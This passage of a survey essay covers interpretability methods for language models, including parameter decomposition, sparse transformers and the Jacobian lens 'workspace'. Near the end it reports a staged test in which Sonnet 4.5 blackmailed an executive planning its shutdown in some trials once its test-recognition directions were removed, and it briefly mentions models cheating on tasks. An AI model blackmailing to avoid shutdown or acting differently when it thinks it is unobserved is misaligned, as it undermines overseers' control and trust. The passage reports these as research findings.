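The Dallas graph looks like a complex localization, with one group of features for finding the state and another for naming its capital. It covers much less than Wang and colleagues' circuit, which was meant to explain a task across many sentences, while the graph explains one answer to one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare such graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did on one occasion, rather than to the program itself.

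The number of nodes in a graph depends heavily on the pruning setting and on how finely the transcoder divides up concepts, so hundreds of connected nodes do not necessarily indicate an integrated system. Ameisen and colleagues collected 12 prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. Larger transcoders had even more specialized features, so they can make the same computation look more complicated.

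The method can also hide interactions. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, separate transcoders showed features for the city and the country strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this to a few features in the first layer, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that it would be unfaithful if the original model did use the interaction over several layers. Their graphs also omit features that other features have suppressed. In Haiku, features for well-known people suppress a group of features that make the model say it cannot answer. On a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed group does not appear in the graph, although its inactivity is part of the reason the model answers.

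Some properties of the graphs do come from the model. The arrows run one way because a transformer computes each word in a single pass, though this does not settle whether such a pass can be integrated. The changed answers in the Texas and addition experiments came from Haiku itself, so they are evidence about Haiku even if the features are imperfect. But the graphs cannot show that influences between features add up in the model, because Ameisen and colleagues made those influences additive by fixing attention and normalization.

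Simon's idea of near-decomposability therefore remains largely untested here. Ameisen and colleagues did carry their predictions over many layers, but the predictions got steadily worse. This could be because small interactions that the graph ignores gradually add up. It could also be because the model's parts are fairly separate but the transcoder has divided them in the wrong places. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

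## Curved features, weight components and networks trained to be sparse

SAEs and transcoders may divide a model in the wrong places, so researchers have tried other approaches. Some have looked for features that occupy a curve or a plane instead of a single direction. Others have divided the weights instead of the activations. A third group has trained new networks with few connections, so that their parts are easier to separate.

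### Days of the week in a circle

An SAE represents each feature as a single direction that varies only in strength. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) described features that do not fit this form. A language model's activations for the seven days of the week lie at the corners of a heptagon, in calendar order, and those for the months form a similar twelve-cornered figure. Both figures need at least two dimensions, so no single direction represents "day of the week".

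A dictionary of straight directions can reproduce a circle only by dividing it into pieces. Activations in an SAE are never negative, so each entry covers a single ray from the center. Suppose the points lie all around a circle of radius one, and the dictionary has four entries at right angles. A point halfway between two entries needs an activation of 0.71 from each, a total of 1.41. With seven evenly spaced entries the highest total is 1.11, and with ten it is 1.05. Each extra entry lowers the sparsity penalty a little, so the penalty favors dividing the circle further as the dictionary grows, even when there is nothing new to find. Feature splitting can arise this way. The resulting list of entries also omits the order of the days, which the circle captures.

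It is less clear whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues noted that their first results showed nothing between neighboring days. They then gave Mistral 7B, a mid-sized public model, phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early version moved toward Sunday on the circle and the late version toward Tuesday, as if positions between the days represented times in between.

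In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this more thoroughly, mainly on the public model Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activations about as far as clock times did. Pushing an activation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but an equally large push along a time-related direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. When the researchers moved an activation around the circle in an early layer, the model's behavior changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. Weekdays in ordinary web text also fell into seven clusters.

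The days therefore behave more like seven separate states arranged in a circle. Some of the stepped pattern came from the model's scores for the names of the days, but a weaker version remained when Gupta and colleagues excluded those names. A dictionary with seven entries may describe how the model distinguishes the days better than a smooth ring does, although it omits the order of the days.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

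In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a curve that is harder to reduce to a few separate states. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a similar shape with more dimensions. The model's task was to predict line breaks in text with a fixed width. A language model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out how long the current line is. It also has to infer the width from earlier lines and judge whether the next word will fit. Claude 3.5 Haiku could predict the breaks by the third line for every width the researchers tried, from 15 to 150 characters.

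The researchers started with an attribution graph and a dictionary of 10 million features. Ten of these features tracked the number of characters in the current line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and for most counts two features were active together. They then averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. The ten features marked places along this curve, and the relative strength of neighboring features gave the position between them.

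If the model represented character counts along a straight line, it would need a far larger activation for 150 characters than for one to keep neighboring counts distinguishable. A curve through several dimensions can keep them apart while all the activations stay about the same size.

Interventions confirmed that Haiku uses the curve. Removing the six-dimensional space substantially hurt the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count within that space, with the rest of the activations unchanged, affected whether the model broke the line. This is a successful localization of one quantity, if a six-dimensional space counts as a part of the model.

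Several attention heads produce the curve together. In the first layer, five heads each contribute a nearly straight line, and the bends appear only when their outputs are added. Heads in the second layer refine this rough character count. Later heads compare the count with the line width, and each is most sensitive at a different distance from the end of the line. One of them gives similar outputs when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain, so the other heads' outputs are needed to tell these cases apart.

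So the curve works as a single part for the layers that read it, but many heads produce it together. Describing what one head contributes requires mentioning the others, as in an integrated system. The heads within a layer mostly combine by addition, though, which is about the simplest way for parts to interact. This is weaker evidence of integration than the toy network that computed absolute values, where one neuron undid another's side effects.

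Gurnee and colleagues say that dictionaries impose a "complexity tax" by breaking one object into many features and connections. Describing the curve directly avoids much of this complexity, but only because the researchers knew which quantity to look for and could average the activations for each of its values. Nobody can list the values of "harmful intent" in the same way. The researchers also still needed the dictionary, because they had made little progress with other methods until they used its features to identify the right quantities. It is unclear how many models count this way. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applies the same set-up to public models and finds that size alone does not determine how well they handle line breaks.

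### Dividing the weights

Weights carry out a computation, and activations are its results. As the hand-built network showed, a transcoder can match a layer's results while skipping its steps. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, it is natural to search for them there rather than in the activations.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. It treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, θ, and writes this as a sum of components, each a list of the same length:

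θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, using bits of weights scattered over several layers. Ideally, one component would contain all those bits and nothing else. Removing it would change the output when the network needed the fact and make no difference otherwise. Training tries to find such components by imposing three requirements:

1. The components must add up to the original weights.
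2. Each input should need only a few of them. The method estimates how much each component influences the output, keeps the most influential ones, and trains these to reproduce the original output by themselves.
3. Each component should be simple, which means that it involves few layers and few directions within them. Without this rule, the whole network could count as a single component.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of toy network. In the superposition network of Elhage and colleagues, it found one component for each feature, even though the features shared dimensions. It also found one component for each function in a network that computed more functions than it had neurons, and in a version where the functions were spread over several layers. Bhagat and colleagues' objection to the second network makes that result less secure than it first seemed.

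The method was impractical for larger networks. Every component took as much memory as the whole network, and the results were right only for a narrow range of settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, therefore divided each weight matrix W into much smaller pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The first piece reads the input along the direction v₁ and writes its result along u₁. For each input, a second network gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1, and requires the output to stay the same. A piece with g = 1 is therefore left intact, while a piece with g = 0 can be scaled by any amount from 0 to 1. A penalty on g pushes the method to treat as many pieces as possible as unnecessary.

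This comes close to making near-decomposability a training objective, since no combination of the pieces that an input does not need may affect the network's output on that input. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones. Each piece belongs to one matrix, so someone still has to group the pieces that work together. This was easy here only because the researchers already knew the mechanisms.

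### From toy networks to language models

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) went on to decompose a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their new version, VPD, supplements the random tests with an adversarial search for the combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal does the most damage. The decomposition is trained to keep that damage small. Of the 38,912 pieces available, the decomposition used about 10,000 overall and an average of 205 at each position in a text.

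VPD avoided feature splitting, one of the main faults of SAEs. When the researchers gave transcoders more entries, the transcoders used nearly all of them. VPD kept between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces in regular use even when the number available grew eightfold. Its training rule discourages splitting. If VPD replaced one piece with ten narrower copies and marked only one as necessary at a time, the random tests would often leave the other nine switched on, and the output would be much too large.

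Many of the pieces also have recognizable roles. One in the second attention layer responds to the word "it", and another to forms of "to be". A piece can span several attention heads, which helps when heads share a function. For instance, two large pieces together make several heads in that layer attend to recent words, and removing one of them greatly reduced this attention. Bushnaq and colleagues also changed the emoticons the model predicted by editing a single piece.

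But when the model used only the pieces that VPD marked as necessary, it predicted text only about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. Some pieces took part in two unrelated computations, so they were still polysemantic.

The adversarial search also did more damage when it ran for longer. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the damaged model's predictions diverged from the original's, with zero meaning perfect agreement. The divergence rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of search to 40.2 after 320. The model evidently needs some sets of the "unnecessary" pieces. Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing names also failed under a similar search.

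Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a good decomposition has to survive every such search. An opponent can combine many tiny interactions that would never matter together in normal use, and a description that ignored them could still be accurate for nearly every purpose. They say they do not know how much robustness is enough. If weak interactions add up to a large effect only in combinations that never arise naturally, the model could still be nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. The experiment does not show that those combinations never arise naturally.

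The method also has difficulty separating mechanisms that a model uses nearly all the time, because it distinguishes parts largely by which inputs need them. For example, the two parts behind attention to recent words were each in use on more than 96% of tokens. In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, someone defending the method thought separation would become much more manageable once circuits were not in constant use.

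The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* nevertheless called the approach "more-or-less ready" for larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) had less success with it in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They applied VPD and a method of their own to one weight matrix in each of three models. They then showed a language model five texts, four on which one piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

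| Model | VPD | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

The developers of a competing method ran this test, and they used single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed a whole model at once. VPD might do better under other conditions, but the test shows that success on a four-layer model may not carry over to a model with billions of parameters. By late 2026, researchers had decomposed individual matrices in models of that size, but the largest model they had decomposed throughout was GPT-2 small, which Cao and colleagues divided into 442,368 pieces across 72 matrices.

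Cao and colleagues think VPD struggles because a weight matrix can be split into a sum of pieces in many ways, and the weights alone do not show which split matches the model's computation. They therefore tie each piece to a feature in the activations, much like an SAE feature, and train the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output directly. With this method, they found pieces in GPT-2 small that carry out several steps of the name task. Removing one pair of these pieces from an S-inhibition head largely suppressed the head's usual attention pattern. Another piece was too broad for the task, because it represented "the word after a name" rather than the narrower "the word after John".

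This solution gives up some of the advantages of parameter decomposition. The pieces now depend on a dictionary of activations, which the original method was meant to avoid. Cao and colleagues also dropped the rule that unnecessary pieces must be removable in any combination, and that rule protected VPD from feature splitting.

### Networks trained to have few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily share a concept with many other neurons, so this method discourages superposition during training instead of trying to undo it later.

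The researchers made up 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task while the rest of the network was held at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task. Ablation therefore gave the expected result both when it removed the circuit and when it removed everything else, which often doesn't happen in ordinary networks.

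One example of complex localization at the level of single weights is a circuit that determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes (individual neurons or channels) and nine connections. One node is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

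Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and uses a high average to detect that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues predicted from this circuit that a long list would dilute the average and make the model miss the outer list. The full model did make this mistake, which is good evidence for their account.

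These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At a given size, making the weights sparser produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some polysemanticity also remained. In the more complex tasks, a concept was often spread across several nodes that also had other functions.

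Some researchers are now trying to explain these networks one weight at a time. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes Weightpedia, a project by Arnau Marin Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim. In this project, a weight counts as understood if someone can write a short program that predicts when it matters.

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, would build localization into the hardware as well. They argue that a system becomes more interpretable the more it allows researchers to match functions with places. One of their models for this is a statistical method that adds up a separate contribution from each input:

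y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Anyone can examine f₁ without knowing the other inputs, but the method can't capture effects that depend on two inputs together unless it includes extra terms for them. Seet and colleagues propose machines that pass less information between nodes and compensate with more capable nodes. They argue from analogy and a survey of possible hardware, without experiments, and expect such machines to compete mainly on smaller datasets.

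More capable nodes could also just move the problem into the nodes, since researchers can know which node does a job without knowing how it does it. Seet and colleagues propose limiting this by penalizing complicated interactions within nodes. They also acknowledge that biological neurons, their main precedent, compute functions that people find hard to describe.

### Building parts and finding them

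The small circuits in sparse networks show that a transformer can do certain tasks with separate, simple parts. They are little evidence of whether an ordinary transformer does so, because the researchers imposed the sparsity that makes the parts separate. Unlike ordinary training, sparse training gives a reason to expect stable parts, but only in the networks trained that way.

Making an existing network sparse can change how it works, and does not necessarily make its computation simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports on a GPT-2 model trained further until its attention heads drew on far fewer words. Its circuits overlapped with those of the original by only about 40% to 50%, and the paper concludes that the extra training had partly reorganized the computation. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), removing most of the weights from an image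 classifier made the remaining weights more modular, but the circuits for recognizing particular classes were no smaller, and in the main comparison they were slightly larger.

Gao and colleagues have some evidence that their results apply more widely. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, as expected from the bracket circuit. This evidence is only suggestive, because two models can make the same mistake for different reasons.

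For a more direct comparison, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small networks called bridges to translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The ordinary model evidently has activations that correspond to these signals. However, the researchers had trained the sparse model to match the ordinary one and changed one node at a time, so these experiments do not show that the ordinary model connects the signals in the same way.

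## A shared workspace, and readouts that name no parts

Curves, weight components and sparse circuits all explain a network piece by piece. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) makes a claim about how a whole language model is organized. It reports that a small share of the model's activations works as a common store, which many parts of the model write to and read from. The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, in which the brain has many specialized processes that mostly work separately, and a channel of limited capacity makes a few selected pieces of information available to all of them.

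If language models work this way, explaining their reasoning requires describing how information moves between their parts. That makes the workspace the best candidate so far for Bechtel and Richardson's third stage.

### From an activation to a list of words

Suppose someone slightly changes the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final activations at that position and at every later one. For small changes the effect is nearly proportional, and a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian describes it. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

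J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over all prompts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

To read an activation h, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own last step:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here *norm* rescales the result, W_U turns it into a score for every word or word piece in the vocabulary, and *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens.

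Averaging over prompts separates a concept from its use in any one prompt. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in each of three prompts. It also raises the score of "eight" by 3 in the one prompt about legs, but leaves "eight" unchanged in the other two. The averages are 2 for "spider" and 1 for "eight", so the lens links the direction mainly to "spider".

An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's last step to earlier activations, as if every layer used the same coordinates. It works nearly as well in late layers but poorly in early ones. The tuned lens, another older method, is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer, and tends to show the answer instead of the steps before it. Cross-layer transcoders have a similar fault.

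Each word has its own direction at each layer. Because there are more words than dimensions, a mixture of enough word directions could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that combine positive amounts of only a few word directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of its variance.

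### Five tests of a workspace

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model. They tested whether the J-space has five properties we would expect from global workspace theory.

The model should be able to report what the workspace contains. When the researchers asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. Swapping the soccer direction for the rugby one changed the answer to "Rugby". This result follows partly from the method, since the lens is designed to find directions that affect words. For a harder test, the researchers took concept directions they had found without the lens and split each into a J-space part, which held only 6% to 7% of its variance, and the rest. With both parts scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials,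 compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

Instructions should be able to change the workspace's contents. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Telling the model to ignore a concept produced fewer traces of it than telling the model to concentrate on it, but more than not mentioning it.

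If the model reasons through a shared workspace, changing what is in the workspace should change its answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" along the way. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer to 6. Over 50 such questions, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. It took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers themselves, which suggests that the spider direction doesn't just contain some of the answer "8". If it did, both swaps should work at the same depth.

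Different processes should also be able to use the same contents. The researchers applied the same swap, from France to China, to questions about capitals, languages and continents, and the answers changed accordingly. The California experiment with attribution graphs had changed only one kind of answer. The swaps were less reliable than these examples suggest. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Number words had the lowest success rate, and most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap.

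Finally, routine processing should not need the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

They found the same split in the line-break task, where Haiku had tracked line length along a curve. When Sonnet only had to continue the text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When Sonnet was asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently keeps a count it can use for line breaks without the J-space, and brings that count into the J-space when a question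 requires it.

### What survives without the J-space

To suppress the whole J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at every position, over a range of layers. They spared words that the intact model was about to say, so that the damage would fall on reasoning and not on output. They then tested the model on 14 tasks, which included these:

| Little change, even with the heaviest suppression | Fell well below the intact Haiku 4.5 |
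|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Two-step questions (close to zero with the heaviest suppression) |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Trivia questions without a passage |
| Judging sentiment | Summaries |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translation |
| Picking the odd one out | Analogies, simple ciphers and sonnets |

On ordinary text, most of the model's predictions changed much less than on the two-step questions. When they did change, the model often lost something it had inferred from context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, and continued with fluent but generic text.

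The pattern does not neatly separate reasoning from routine tasks. Language models translate and answer trivia questions constantly, yet they got worse at both. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, but then the finding that automatic tasks survive would be true by definition. They acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. The experiments with Spanish and line lengths are better evidence, because both kinds of task used the same information and only one kind responded to the swap.

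### Layers, capacity and connections

The lens gave mostly unreadable lists in the first third of the model. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, it showed concepts that persisted from word to word, and after that it showed the next word of output. The lens may approximate early layers badly, so the researchers looked for a change at the same depth without using the lens. They replaced the input for a country's name with a mixture of the inputs for two countries and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture. From about the 38% mark, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

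About 25 word directions were typically active at once, though many corresponded to aspects of a single idea. As the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read appeared in the lens across all layers, and only one or two appeared at any single layer.

The model's weights also act differently on word directions than on other directions. In the middle layers, the next block of neurons amplified word directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. Some attention heads were especially good at copying word directions from one position to another. In one experiment, the researchers added a concept's direction to the model's activations and asked the model what it noticed. The model named the concept in 54% of trials, but in only 9% after the researchers removed the top 1% of these heads. Removing the same number of other heads did not reduce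 the rate.

Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, agree that the results are important but disagree about how much they establish. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, distinguish between claims that a model has a *set* of representations it can report and reason with, a unified *stream* of them with shared rules for what enters and what they affect, or a full workspace that connects specialized modules. They find strong evidence for a set and suggestive evidence for a stream. They point out that broad influence is weak evidence of unity, because the lens selects directions for their large effects, and each direction might produce those effects in a different way.

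Later mathematical work strengthens this objection. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that averaging over positions favors features that change slowly and are closely tied to the output. Some of the persistence that Gurnee and colleagues observed therefore results from how the method selects features, although this doesn't explain why the persistence was missing from the early layers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the lens's signal comes mostly from effects over short distances and from a few positions. A word that ranks high in the lens may often be one that the model is about to output, rather than one it could output much later.

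### Replications and exceptions

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, and two students tried the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a public model. The lens found intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts, and swapping them had the expected effect. Swaps also had a weak effect on the model's verbal reports. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is less capable. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the result did not show that Qwen reasons through that step. Nanda was still persuaded that models have some kind of working memory, and that the lens gives imperfect access to it. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports no success on that much smaller and older model. Gurnee and colleagues had mainly studied large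 commercial models, and said they did not know how the workspace depends on model size.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) challenges the workspace account more directly. It split a model's activations into a J-space part and the rest, and swapped each part separately. Swapping the J-space part left the acceptance rate, the outcome of interest, at 0.45 to 0.47, whether the part contained five word directions or 200. Swapping the rest reduced the rate to zero, which was the full effect. Weighing evidence seems like a task that should need a workspace, so either the J-space captures only some of the representations a model reasons with, or much of its reasoning happens without a shared workspace.

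The J-space may also hold concepts without the relations between them. To understand "the dog chased the cat", a model has to represent which animal did the chasing, which a list of "dog", "cat" and "chase" doesn't specify. Gurnee and colleagues raised this possibility themselves. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested it and found no sign that interventions in the workspace changed how models assign these roles, although steering along the same directions slightly changed two of three models' outputs about roles. The information that determines who did what seems to be outside the workspace.

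### A part or a form of organization

*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, has a section headed "Claude thinks in its J-space". Read literally, the heading is a claim of direct localization, since it places the ability to reason in less than a tenth of the model's activity. The suppression experiment seems to support that claim, much as damage to Broca's area seemed to show that the brain had a center for speech.

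The experiments justify the narrower claim that the J-space holds intermediate results which other parts of the model compute and use. When the model answers that a spider has eight legs, the J-space holds "spider", but other parts have to work out that the animal is a spider and look up how many legs it has. Removing what the J-space holds could therefore stop the model from finishing a calculation even if the J-space doesn't perform it. Nanda distinguishes methods that find the variables in a computation from methods that find the algorithm, and he places the lens in the first group.

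The J-space is more like Harden and Young's coferment than Buchner's zymase. Fermentation depended on the coferment, but biochemists understood its importance only once they knew how the reactions were connected. The J-space likewise matters because of what reads from it and writes to it.

Even so, a model with a shared store can still be decomposable, and the store could even make it more so. A channel that carries only a handful of ideas at a time would keep the parts it connects fairly independent, as near-decomposability requires. The swaps suggest this, because the researchers could change one concept, leave the rest of the activation alone, and often predict what several other processes would do with it. In a thoroughly integrated system, the effects of a local change should have been less predictable.

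However, more than 90% of the variance lies outside the J-space, and it passes from layer to layer too. Gurnee and colleagues also do not show that there are separate modules on either side of the channel. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* summarizes the objections of Erik Hoel, who complains that Gurnee and colleagues dropped most of the requirements for a workspace to make the definition fit. His complaint is fair on the point of modules, and they openly state that they have not shown these exist.

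The J-space shows some sign of integration in the stricter sense, because its contents depend on the rest of the system. Whether the line length enters it depends on what the model has to do with that length. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during every task with the Spanish passage but affected the answer only in some. That word could still be described as a fixed signal that other parts use when a task requires it. To show stronger integration, researchers would have to explain what determines whether a concept enters the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues say they have not found that mechanism.

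### Loops within a pass and between passes

Within a single pass, a transformer has no feedback. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, consider this a key difference from the brain, where signals circulating between regions sustain the contents of the workspace. They suggest that a transformer's many layers could partly take the place of these loops. Gurnee and colleagues similarly argue that a one-way network can imitate a looped one for as many steps as it has layers. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers.

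This imitation reproduces a sequence of steps, but only part of what feedback does. A later layer can correct an earlier layer's result, but it cannot change how the earlier layer behaves during that pass. In fermentation, by contrast, the last enzyme does change how an earlier reaction behaves. A single pass is therefore integrated, if at all, only under the broader 1993 definition.

The real loop runs between passes, through the words the model has written. Dehaene and Naccache regard this as a possible substitute for the brain's loops, as do Gurnee and colleagues. The loop is narrow, because choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while the residual stream contains thousands of numbers. Attention also gives the model access to activations from earlier passes, but each layer can use only those that a lower layer computed, so the results of the last layers reach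 the first ones only as written words.

The suppression experiment is evidence that this loop matters. With its J-space suppressed, Sonnet did much better on school mathematics problems if it could write out its working than if it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that written text can hold intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to carry. The loop also lets the model correct errors. When the researchers began its answer with a factual error, such as a wrong capital city, the model almost always corrected the error or stopped.

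The case for an integrated system is stronger for a model together with its growing text than for the model during one pass. Attribution graphs and lens readouts each describe a single pass, and researchers who use them one word at a time leave out the feedback through the text. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) applies the lens to Mamba models, a different design in which layers carry an internal state from one token to the next. These models have loops that bypass the written text, but a late layer's state still doesn't feed into an earlier layer.

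### Descriptions in ordinary language

The lens at least ties each word to a direction. Two other recent methods describe an activation without dividing it into parts at all.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Adam Karvonen and colleagues, who introduced the name in December 2025, found that their oracles could recover information that extra training had put into a model, such as a harmful tendency, even when the text the model was processing contained no sign of it. The oracle's answer doesn't identify the neurons or directions it is based on.

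A natural language autoencoder, a method from May 2026, resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses a written description in place of the dictionary entries. It turns an activation into text and then tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. An accurate reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, though a person might not understand the text in the way the system uses it.

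Both methods can express relations and longer phrases that a list of single words cannot. Gurnee and colleagues say the methods also take much more compute to run and are more likely to confabulate, producing plausible descriptions with no basis in the activations. Nanda reports that in a test with an automated auditor, the lens did somewhat better than SAEs and about as well as natural language autoencoders in some settings, but much worse at finding cases where a model had switched languages or cheated on a task. He was not sure that the answers used for scoring were right, because he did not fully trust the autoencoders.

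Nanda's team had announced a "pragmatic" programme in December 2025, some months after its disappointing results with SAEs. It would start from practical safety problems, try simple methods first, and judge them by measurable results, rather than try to reverse-engineer whole models. Nanda applies the same standard in his commentary. He thinks the lens is worth rebuilding for Google's Gemini models because it could suggest why a model did something strange, but he expects false alarms and would not rely on it to confirm an explanation. He writes that the comparison with a global workspace "feels like the least interesting claim to me".

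In a staged safety test by Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the scenario. The model normally attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials, but it did so in 13 after the researchers removed the directions for words of this kind. They concluded that it had behaved well partly because it recognized the test. Nanda objects that removing the directions may have worked partly by stopping the model from writing such words in its reasoning, which would then affect what it did next. The lens doesn't show the steps from "fake" to the decision, so it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

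Bechtel and Richardson's phrase "settling for descriptions" therefore fits some of what these methods produce better than it fits the researchers. Flourens and the vitalists denied that the parts their opponents were looking for existed. A researcher can train an activation oracle without denying that the model has such parts, and can test the oracle's answers by intervening in the model. The pragmatic programme reflects a choice of priorities, and its researchers still use directions and circuits when these help.

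A description can also lead researchers back to mechanisms. While replicating the lens on Qwen, Nanda and his students noticed that it showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" on puns, lines of poetry and other ambiguous text. Steering the model away from those tokens made it less likely to recognize a pun or continue a rhyme, so the tokens may mark a step where the model works out what kind of text it is reading. The evidence is preliminary. Steering at any single position had no effect, and removing the tokens' directions entirely did little.

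## Whether a new choice of parts counts as localization

In little more than a decade, interpretability researchers have assigned functions to neurons, attention heads, dictionary entries, transcoder features, curves and pieces of weight matrices. On the new-parts reading, each change of parts was a new attempt at localization. That holds only if assigning a function to a direction is the same kind of finding as assigning one to an enzyme. One reason to doubt this is that a biochemist can purify an enzyme, while a direction is one of infinitely many possible weighted sums of neuron activations.

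Localizing functions to newly defined parts may be trivial. Someone who can define parts freely can give any system one part per function by defining each part as whatever performs that function.

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) describes a dictionary that takes the freedom to choose parts to its limit. It has a separate entry for every set of activations in the data, so each stretch of text activates its own single entry. No entry is polysemantic, and parts match functions perfectly, but the dictionary explains nothing because it is only a numbered list of the activations.

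### Telling a discovery from a new label

Researchers can test a proposed part by checking whether other methods and training runs find it, whether it helps predict what the network does on new inputs, and whether changing it has the specific effects its label implies. They can also check whether descriptions that use such parts are shorter than descriptions that don't.

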